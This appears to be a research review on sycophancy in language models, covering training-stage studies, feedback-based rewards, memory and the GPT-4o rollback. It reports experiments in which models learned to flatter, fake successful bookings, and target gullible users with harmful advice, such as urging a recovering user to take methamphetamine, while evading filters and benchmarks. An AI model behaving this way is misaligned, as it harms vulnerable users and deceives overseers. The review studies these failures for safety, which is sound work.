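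Older studies had disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies measured two different behaviours. The team gave 13 copies of open models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. Every pretrained model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources.

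In a second experiment, the user objected after the model had answered correctly. The pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version had. In Tülu 3, this tendency began with fine-tuning and decreased with preference training, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

Yao and colleagues also distinguish how far a claim shifts a model from how strongly the model preferred its original answer, since the answer changes only if the shift is larger than that preference. Post-training increased the gap between a model's top answer and its second choice by a factor of two to twenty. A study that counts only changed answers can therefore report less sycophancy when the model has just become more certain of its answers, including the wrong ones.

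*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering 741 copies of 30 open models. The researchers described a moral situation, such as putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, wrote a verdict for the model and then had the user contradict it. Most of the 30 models already gave way before fine-tuning or preference training. Unlike the experiment with objections to correct answers, this one used verdicts that the models hadn't chosen, which may explain why pretrained models gave way so readily. Pretraining can also include chat-like material. In OLMo 3, user disagreement raised the chance of abandoning a verdict by 24 percentage points before the developers added instruction-style data, and by 59 points soon after.

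Later training changed the average by a median of only 11 points, up or down, but it largely determined which questions a model gave way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes and from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. In six models that Huang and Cai examined closely, the copy made after preference training predicted which questions the released model would give way on much better than the pretrained copy, which predicted them poorly.

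This pattern fits the amplification account better than the headline averages do. If the reward gap is positive on some prompts and negative on others, training should raise agreement where the gap is positive and lower it where the gap is negative, with little change in the average. The match doesn't prove the account, since fine-tuning also shaped part of the pattern and the study couldn't isolate a cause. Still, a developer who looks only at average sycophancy before and after preference training could miss most of the training's effect.

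In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to the word "sycophancy" because it implies motives that a language model doesn't have. They prefer "complacency", which they attribute to training data, reward signals and design together. Their objection doesn't affect the mathematics, which doesn't depend on motives, but it puts responsibility on the developers who choose the data and the rewards. Yang and colleagues reach a similar view about responsibility from their measurements.

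### Sycophancy from neutral preferences

A more awkward result for the third premise comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They found that preference training more than doubled one form of sycophancy in OLMo 3. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when challenged rose from 12% to 32%. (Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points at this stage, but their users argued harder and the fine-tuned model was already giving in about 60% of the time.)

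The preference data didn't favour agreement. The preferred answers endorsed the user's stance 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred in 10.6% of cases. Based on the reward gap, training should have made OLMo 3 less sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues trace the rise to which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training pushed OLMo 3 towards the large model's habits and away from the small one's, including habits that hardly appear in the data. When the team swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates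 explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. KTO and several other methods that learn from good and bad examples had the same effect as DPO.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did not remove the effect. An AI judge and probes of the model's internal activity found hardly any sign of sycophancy in the data.

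The amplification theory treats each prompt separately, so it can't capture a habit that spreads from one kind of prompt to another. For example, suppose a company shows users answers from an old chatbot and a newer, more agreeable one, and users prefer the newer one because its code works. Training on those choices might pass on the agreeableness too, even if no user chose an answer for being agreeable. Blank and colleagues didn't test this with real users, and the effect was weaker when many different models had written the answers.

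### From trivia to beliefs about AI

Shapira and colleagues' formula works for any way of dividing answers into two groups, including those that tell a user their chatbot is conscious and those that don't, so it can be applied without knowing which answers are correct. The experiments, however, mostly used questions with known answers, and there are reasons to expect different results on disputed ones.

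When a question has a known answer, a rater's preference for accuracy can outweigh a preference for agreement, which probably helps explain why most of the measured gaps were negative. A rater can't look up whether progress in AI is about to stall, so the preference for accuracy does less to offset the preference for agreement. The starting model is also likely to be less sure. With the gap of 0.99 and a pressure of 1, agreement rises from 50% to 73% when the model is evenly divided, but only from 5% to 12% when it usually disagrees. Questions about chatbot consciousness may be an exception. Developers generally train chatbots not to claim feelings, so the starting probability of agreement may be close to zero.

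How a chatbot handles facts may also be a poor guide to how it handles opinions. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, when it was giving in on a factual question. They then tested the classifier on matters of opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma 3, but 0.91 on facts and only 0.61 on opinions in Llama 3.1. Training that makes Llama better at correcting facts might therefore do little to improve its answers about AI risk.

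None of these studies measured the reward gap for beliefs about AI, but the earlier audit allows a rough estimate. On contested claims about the nature of AI, the more agreeable answer led by 12.1 points in Chatbot Arena. That lead is equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons, or a reward gap of 0.24. With that gap, a model that began evenly divided would agree 56% of the time at pressure 1 and 67% at pressure 3. If the lead is uncertain by eight points either way, the figure at pressure 3 could range from 56% to 77%.

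## Can a model learn to flatter only the users who reward it?

The estimates so far assume that a chatbot gives the same mix of answers to everyone who sends the same kind of prompt. If it could tell these users apart, it could earn more approval by agreeing with those who reward agreement and correcting those who reward correction.

Annotators mostly judge answers to other people's prompts, which reveal nothing about the annotator, so training can only teach a chatbot what pleases annotators on average. A user who clicks thumbs up or down, however, has written half of the conversation, including their opinions, their tone and perhaps some personal history. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out this difference in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and add that annotators who hold their own conversations with a model, as Anthropic's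 early crowdworkers did, reveal the same kind of information.

Even a weak clue about who is validation-seeking can be enough for a model to learn selective flattery. With the invented raters from earlier, agreeing raises the average reward once there is a 12% chance that the user is validation-seeking. If 2% of users are validation-seeking and the chatbot can't spot them, it does best by correcting everybody. Suppose some phrase is seven times as common among validation-seeking users. By Bayes' rule, someone who uses the phrase has a 12.5% chance of being validation-seeking, so the chatbot gets the highest average reward by agreeing with everyone who uses it and correcting the rest. Seven out of eight people it agrees with would have preferred the correction.

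### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues ran the original experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the model on both with KTO, and collected new conversations with the updated model.

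The experiments used four settings, and at first every user in them rewarded bad behaviour in their ratings. Users of a therapy chatbot wanted permission to drink, gamble or steal, and within a few rounds the model was giving it. When a pharmacist proposed selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever and advised her to monitor the inventory. Users of a general chatbot were considering something risky, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the third setting, a booking tool always failed, and the model learned to pretend that the booking had gone through.

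The fourth setting, political questions, is closest to the subject of beliefs about AI. The model had no notes about the user and had to infer their politics from how they phrased the question. It was fairly sycophantic at the start, and by the end it endorsed even the most extreme views.

Some users probably wouldn't reward such answers, so the team repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. The model saw notes on each user, supposedly from earlier sessions. Some notes described users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the simulator had these users reward answers that affirmed them. Other notes described independent users, who rewarded the model for telling them no. Even when only 2% of users wanted affirmation, the model learned to encourage them and behaved normally with everyone else.

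In one pair of conversations, a model trained with 10% such users gave opposite advice in response to the same message. Pedro, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days, asks whether a small hit would get him through his shifts. The model told him to take it when his notes described him as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days and suggested exercise or meditation. The team had the model write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

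### Safeguards that missed it

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model still became consistently harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the user would discover at the airport.

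Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had rewarded bad behaviour, and when only 2% had, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model in the therapy setting stayed about as harmful as before, so a developer relying on the tests would probably think it had become safer. An AI judge could still recognise the harm in the therapy and political settings when it read conversations like those used in training. Public benchmarks don't reveal the harmful behaviour because their questions lack the cues that trigger it.

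### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment assumes that some users reward harmful validation. In the overspending conversations, the simulator's instructions stated that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Real preferences look much weaker, even among the Chatbot Arena users who seemed closed to disagreement. The simulated users also rated every conversation, while real users rarely rate at all. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority has to rate this way. This is a fair answer to the objection about weak preferences but not to the one about scarce ratings, since 2% of users would provide very little data if they seldom rated.

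Another objection is that notes describing a user as gullible make it almost obvious whom to target. The team checked this with four variations in which half of the users rewarded harmful validation. In one, the only clue was that these users' favourite colour was red and the others' was blue. The model learned to target them faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, it had no notes and had to tell the groups apart by subtle differences in their messages, which it struggled to do after one message but did easily after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on what they wrote next, and it gave harmful answers to 75% of the users who wanted them and 20% of those who didn't.

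So the clue can be meaningless, and the chatbot can even pick it up during the conversation. But a population split in half is an easy case, because even a weak clue makes one type of user more likely than the other. The variations don't show that a weak clue would still work if only 2% of users were susceptible.

Llama-3-8B is also small by current standards, but Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings, with half of the users susceptible. Larger models targeted less in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but more with general advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

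The difference seems to come from how the model could tell what kind of user it was talking to. In the therapy setting, notes described the user as vulnerable, and larger models responded more cautiously. In the advice setting, the model had to recognize validation-seeking from the way a message was written, which larger models did better. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the advice chatbot a therapist's role, added notes about vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the results resembled those from the therapy setting.

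In the study's advice setting, models that scored as more sycophantic before training went on to target users more, with a correlation of 0.87. A sycophancy test may therefore help predict which models are at risk, even if it can't detect targeting afterwards. The users were again simulated, though, and the trend, found in models of up to 14 billion parameters, may not hold for the largest ones.

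### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users' wishes are hard to see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them written by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

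When the users' goals were hidden, the model became more willing to endorse all users, not just those seeking validation, and this effect grew with the number of validation-seeking users in training. It cleared at-fault posters about 13 percentage points more often than before training, and 11 points more often when they had asked to be told if they were wrong. It could still distinguish blameless posters from at-fault ones as well as before, but it approved of both more often.

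When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the same method taught the model to target its flattery. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it endorsed those at fault less often than the original model had, by 5 to 31 points depending on the training run. A tester who sent only requests with these other goals might conclude that training had made the model more candid.

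In Zhang and colleagues' training data, a classifier using a user's opening message correctly predicted what they wanted only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also rarely challenged users, so it had few chances to learn which of them would have welcomed it. To flatter only the users who reward it, a model therefore seems to need a usable clue to who they are, and without one it flatters the other users as well.

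The team also tested six public models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, and no model's increase was limited to people asking for validation.

### Memory and personalisation

The clue in the therapy experiment took the form of notes about the user, which many chatbots now save and add to later conversations. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but here a user's profile could become the trigger through ordinary feedback.

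Trained chatbots tend to agree more when they have notes about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on conflicts in which the person asking was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to mention any fault 45 percentage points more often with the profile than without it. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

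Much of this may be general agreeableness. The raw conversations contained more information than the profiles but raised agreement by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the three affected models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which could explain a lot of the difference. If the models were targeting individual students, their agreement should have depended on how well they understood each student's personality, but it made no detectable difference. Students did find, however, that political explanations moved towards their own views only when the model had guessed those views correctly, by up to half a point on a four-point scale.

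The larger experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed a clearer effect of the profile's content. They gave 14 models invented users' messages that called for some disagreement. Adding a profile that fitted the user raised undeserved agreement by 7 points on average, while adding another user's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Even without profiles, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from the most open users. This gap is consistent with targeting, but the two groups' messages may have differed in other ways.

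*PersistBench* (2026) reports that switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, although they still failed about 30% of the time. The AI judge saw the user's saved beliefs whether memory was on or off, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as sycophancy.

None of these studies traced the behaviour to ratings. A model might favour answers that match a user's profile simply because it has learned to use whatever its prompt contains.

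There is even less evidence from real users' ratings. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on hearts from real users and measured the average increase in hearts, which can't show whether the chatbot treated some users differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in production, describes reward models that predicted thumbs ratings from the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, and from the user's mood in earlier messages. A model trained on real feedback can evidently predict from context who is likely to approve. That prediction adds the same bonus to every answer in a conversation, so it doesn't favour one answer over another. It would become targeting if the reward model also learned which answers each kind of user prefers.

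### Users who signal a belief about AI

No published experiment has trained a chatbot on ratings from people with known beliefs about AI, so applying these results to them is inference. Still, these people seem easy to identify. A user who writes "my AI has woken up" reveals far more about what they might reward than a fondness for red would. A chatbot trained on such users' ratings could learn to claim feelings to believers while giving everyone else the usual careful answer. People who think AI will end the world or is all hype often reveal it in their wording, as in "Why is AI such a scam?", and the results on political questions suggest that larger models may be better at detecting such cues.

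The chatbot would be responding to the stated belief, not to a wish for validation. If it can't distinguish Anna from Ben, the two believers from earlier, it gives Anna the answers that Ben's ratings rewarded.

Memory would preserve the clue across conversations. A saved note that a user believes the assistant is conscious could influence its replies months later, even in conversations that begin with an unrelated question. Memory also lets users appeal to past conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether personalised chatbots confirm memories they don't have. If a user insists that the chatbot said last week that it was afraid of deletion, an agreeable chatbot might confirm this even though the conversation never took place, and so strengthen the user's belief that it is conscious.

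The effect may be weaker than in the simulations because the measured preference for agreement on the nature of AI is small, and a chatbot trained not to claim feelings gives users few chances to reward such a claim. Eshuijs and colleagues found that safety training provided similar protection in the therapy setting. But it wouldn't prevent predictions of catastrophe or dismissals of AI, which a chatbot can easily produce.

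A stance-reversal test would detect targeting that depends on the user's stated belief, since its prompts include that belief. It could miss targeting that depends on the user's tone or on saved notes. To detect that, a tester would have to repeat the test with realistic memory profiles and messages as insistent as Ben's.

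## User approval and engagement as training signals in deployed chatbots

The simulated users in the targeting experiments rated every conversation on one scale. Real users give companies messier feedback. OpenAI and Meta have described in some detail what happened when they trained on it, and their accounts are the best available evidence on the fifth premise, that nothing else in training offsets a preference for agreement.

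### Approval, choices and return visits

A thumbs-up records that a user approved of one answer. A choice between two answers records which one the user preferred, even if both were bad. Engagement signals, such as return visits and conversation length, record what users did, whatever they thought of the answers. For example, a user who gets help fixing a spreadsheet may approve of the chatbot and leave at once, while another may argue with it for two hours because it annoys them.

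Approval and engagement signals can favour opposite behaviour. When Meta trained its chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, or hearts, the new versions earned more hearts but asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to end conversations, which a reward for long conversations would have discouraged. In one example, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

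Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations also risks training it to validate users. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people harmed by chatbots, conversations ran substantially longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship, or after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether those messages kept people talking or whether attached users talked more anyway.

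Meta has also trained directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested eight new models on the public for seven days each. Seven of them increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%.

Engagement over a week can't be attributed to any single answer, so the team needed substitute measures that could be tied to one. It relied mainly on annotators' choices between two answers. It made less use of models that predicted users' behaviour, because the data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team ended up using only two of these models to select examples for further training. One predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and the other whether they would give a thumbs-up.

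Users' clicks therefore had less influence on these characters than one might expect, but the annotators were ranking answers by how engaging they were. Paid raters offset users' taste for validation only when told to judge something else, such as accuracy.

### Raising the weight on hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to a controlled test of the fifth premise in a real product. Before training on the heart-predicting reward model, Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict how users would react to a new chatbot. They ran ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average reward-model score with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is strong.

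Predicting which version of a chatbot people will like is easier than predicting their reaction to a single answer. Given an answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by annotators, and 0.3 on safety.

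| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live test with about a million prompts per version. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages. The 9.7% increase is much less certain and could be from under 1% to about 19%.

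Helpfulness fell even though the weight on its reward stayed the same. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can change a chatbot, so the more the chatbot changes to earn heart reactions, the less it can change to improve anything else. A developer can therefore weaken an existing safeguard just by adding a new reward.

The chatbot changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues warn that the reward model, used alone, "would over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone", and recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

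This fits the benign possibility that users' approval makes a chatbot warmer without making it more agreeable about facts, but the experiment didn't measure whether the chatbot endorsed more false beliefs. It is a little worrying that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

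A correction also denies users something they wanted, so training on heart reactions may discourage corrections in the same way. The safety reward might not offset this, because Meta trained it on harmful requests, and telling someone that their chatbot is conscious doesn't look like a response to a harmful request.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would stay. Users who gave hearts to a ten percentage point higher share of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Satisfied people probably both click hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't mean that earning hearts keeps users. Even if it did, the version with the most weight on hearts raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which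 on this estimate would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main check on sycophancy.

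An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main reward favours a correction over an agreeing answer by 0.5 points, and the thumbs reward favours the agreeing answer by 1 point. If a share w of the total weight goes to thumbs, the combined reward gap is

$$1 \times w - 0.5 \times (1 - w) = 1.5w - 0.5$$

The total reward is higher for corrections than for agreement until thumbs ratings make up a third of the weight. At 10%, agreeing scores 0.35 less than correcting, and training at pressure 3 would lower a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 13%. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.1 more, and the same training would raise the rate from 30% to 37%.

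The main reward provides this protection only if it favours corrections. In the difficult conversations described earlier, Anthropic's standard reward model on average neither rewarded nor penalised disempowering answers much. A reward like that would not offset users' approval of such answers, so giving that approval even a small weight could make the total reward favour them.

The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose it. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test on some users, comparing how different groups responded to each version. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally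 as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so the company was testing HH partly on the same kind of approval it had trained HH to win. The results could show that people liked the model, but not whether they liked it for useful answers or for flattery. The tests also let user approval influence which version OpenAI released. Even if OpenAI had removed thumbs ratings from training, it could still have picked the most flattering of the remaining versions based on the A/B results.

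The company's other evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy, so the only check for it was staff trying the model by hand. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers and staff warned of sycophancy before launch. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI says it launched the model because trial users had responded well, and that doing so was a mistake.

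Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version of the model.

The complaints helped expose a problem that hadn't shown up in the ratings, perhaps because people were comparing their experiences. A user who clicks thumbs up sees only their own conversation, and being told that their idea is brilliant seems less suspicious before they learn that everyone else is told the same thing. However, the people who complained may not have been typical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and most people may have liked HH and been happy to keep it.

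### How much the thumbs ratings explain

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part, that users' feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that this probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams inside the company traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

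Fortune (2025) reported another possible cause, a line in the system prompt about matching the user's "vibe". Before the rollback, OpenAI made an emergency change to the prompt that was meant to reduce much of the harm. The company evidently thought instructions could make a large difference, but that doesn't establish that the old instructions caused the problem.

The timing also limits how much the new reward can explain. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, and Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes GG. The company says the April update introduced the thumbs reward, so that reward can't have made GG sycophantic. Ratings may still have influenced GG in some other way, since in its first explanation OpenAI described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

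HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, also didn't start people's beliefs that their chatbots were conscious. The Reddit accounts of awakened chatbots described earlier increased sharply around the start of April, about three weeks before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The GPT-4o case is therefore decent evidence that users' ratings can help make a product sycophantic once other rewards stop compensating, but much weaker evidence that ratings are the usual cause. OpenAI is well placed to find out because it often tests changes separately before combining them. It could train the April model with and without the thumbs reward and compare how often each version gives in to users.

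### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how. It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

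Return visits are probably a better measure of usefulness than time spent, since a quick answer can be a good one. But HH would have scored well on this measure, because users came back to it more. In the experiments on what users prefer, people who received sycophantic answers were also more willing to use the chatbot again. Measuring satisfaction or return visits later helps only if people eventually notice that an answer misled them.

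Engagement signals also give heavy users more influence. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and they sometimes discussed AI consciousness with it. Heavy use may not have caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, when a product team counts visits, these users affect the total more than people who visit once a week.

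GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that month that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wanted without accidentally exploiting users with very fragile mental health. The company later let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This could satisfy people who miss the warmth without making the chatbot agree with them, provided the friendly setting changes only the tone.

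Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write in the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman wanted to make more use of one-click feedback from users, which had increased daily use.

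Using this feedback again need not bring back sycophancy. OpenAI now has tests it lacked in April 2025, and a strong enough reward for accuracy could keep the total reward in favour of corrections. The company also has legal reasons to be careful. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against it in November 2025 and a letter the next month in which 42 state attorneys general demanded that developers put safeguards on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". But without knowing how the rewards are weighted, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to producing another sycophantic model like HH.

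GPT-4o remained available, and its most devoted users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. They complained that GPT-5.2 had more guardrails, including some that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

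Even a group this small may supply many of the ratings on prompts about loving a chatbot or believing it loves you back. Their protest also shows that a company can lose approval by making a chatbot less validating, even if the new model gives better advice.

### Feedback that doesn't set the reward

Companies can learn from users without rewarding whatever users approve of. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI said that the default model it released in May 2026 made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Users' complaints helped to choose the test questions, but the test measured accuracy. A user who is sure that his chatbot is conscious could flag a careful answer as wrong, but his complaint would not make "yes, I'm conscious" the right answer.

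People seldom flag a mistake that pleases them, so a false answer telling Ben that he was right would probably never reach the test. The same model draws on more of each user's past chats, files and email, if they have connected their accounts. That may make its answers more useful, but it also provides more of the clues about a user's beliefs that made models more agreeable in the memory experiments.

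*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI uses engagement more directly to improve the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In each round, the company tests up to three new prompts, all reviewed by clinicians, against the current one on real users. It first rules out any new prompt that does worse on safety or sycophancy tests. It then adopts the remaining prompt that most increases the share of users who return the next day, or keeps the current one if none does better.

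In the invented GPT-4o example, the scores are added together, so enough approval can make up for any amount of flattery. Slingshot's rule instead rejects any prompt that fails the sycophancy test, however many people it brings back. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for Meta's chatbot, which would earn credit for hearts only when its answer was also helpful.

The rule can miss small changes if the test behind it isn't sensitive enough. Suppose the test can't reliably detect an increase in sycophancy of less than two percentage points, and each new prompt has to match only the one before it. Ten rounds that each add one point could make the chatbot ten points more sycophantic without any prompt failing. Comparing every candidate with the original prompt as well would catch this drift, but it would require one more test.

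## Reweighting raters, and whether doing so is fair

Slingshot's rule limits what approval can do, but it counts every user the same. A developer can also reweight ratings, giving some more influence than others. The table applies several rules to the worked example of rater mix, in which validation-seeking users pick the agreeing answer 95% of the time and everyone else picks it 40% of the time. It shows that answer's share of the vote under each rule, first when validation-seeking users are 5% of raters but rate five times as often as others, and then when they are 60% of the people who write "my AI has woken up".

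| Rule | Data it needs | 5% of raters, rating often | 60% of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all ratings equally | Any ratings | 51% | 73% |
| Weight by the inverse of the chance of rating | How often each user rates | 43% | 73% |
| Weight by estimated reliability | Several raters per comparison | 61% | 83% |
| Take the median rater | Many ratings per person | 40% | 95% |
| Bridging | Several raters per answer, with different views | 68% | 68% |

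No rule in the table brings agreement below half on the "woken up" prompts, and two of them make it worse.

### Correcting for who leaves feedback

Survey researchers often give extra weight to responses from the kinds of people who seldom reply. A developer can do the same with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a user rates a fraction e of the answers they receive, each of their ratings gets a weight of 1/e. Suppose validation-seeking users rate 5% of answers and everyone else rates 1%, so their ratings get weights of 20 and 100 respectively. If 1,000 users, 50 of them validation-seeking, each see one answer, the 50 leave 2.5 ratings on average and the other 950 leave 9.5. The weighted totals are 50 and 950, which restores the true proportions and brings agreement back to 43%. Uneven weights make the result noisier, but here only about as much as discarding 13% of the ratings would.

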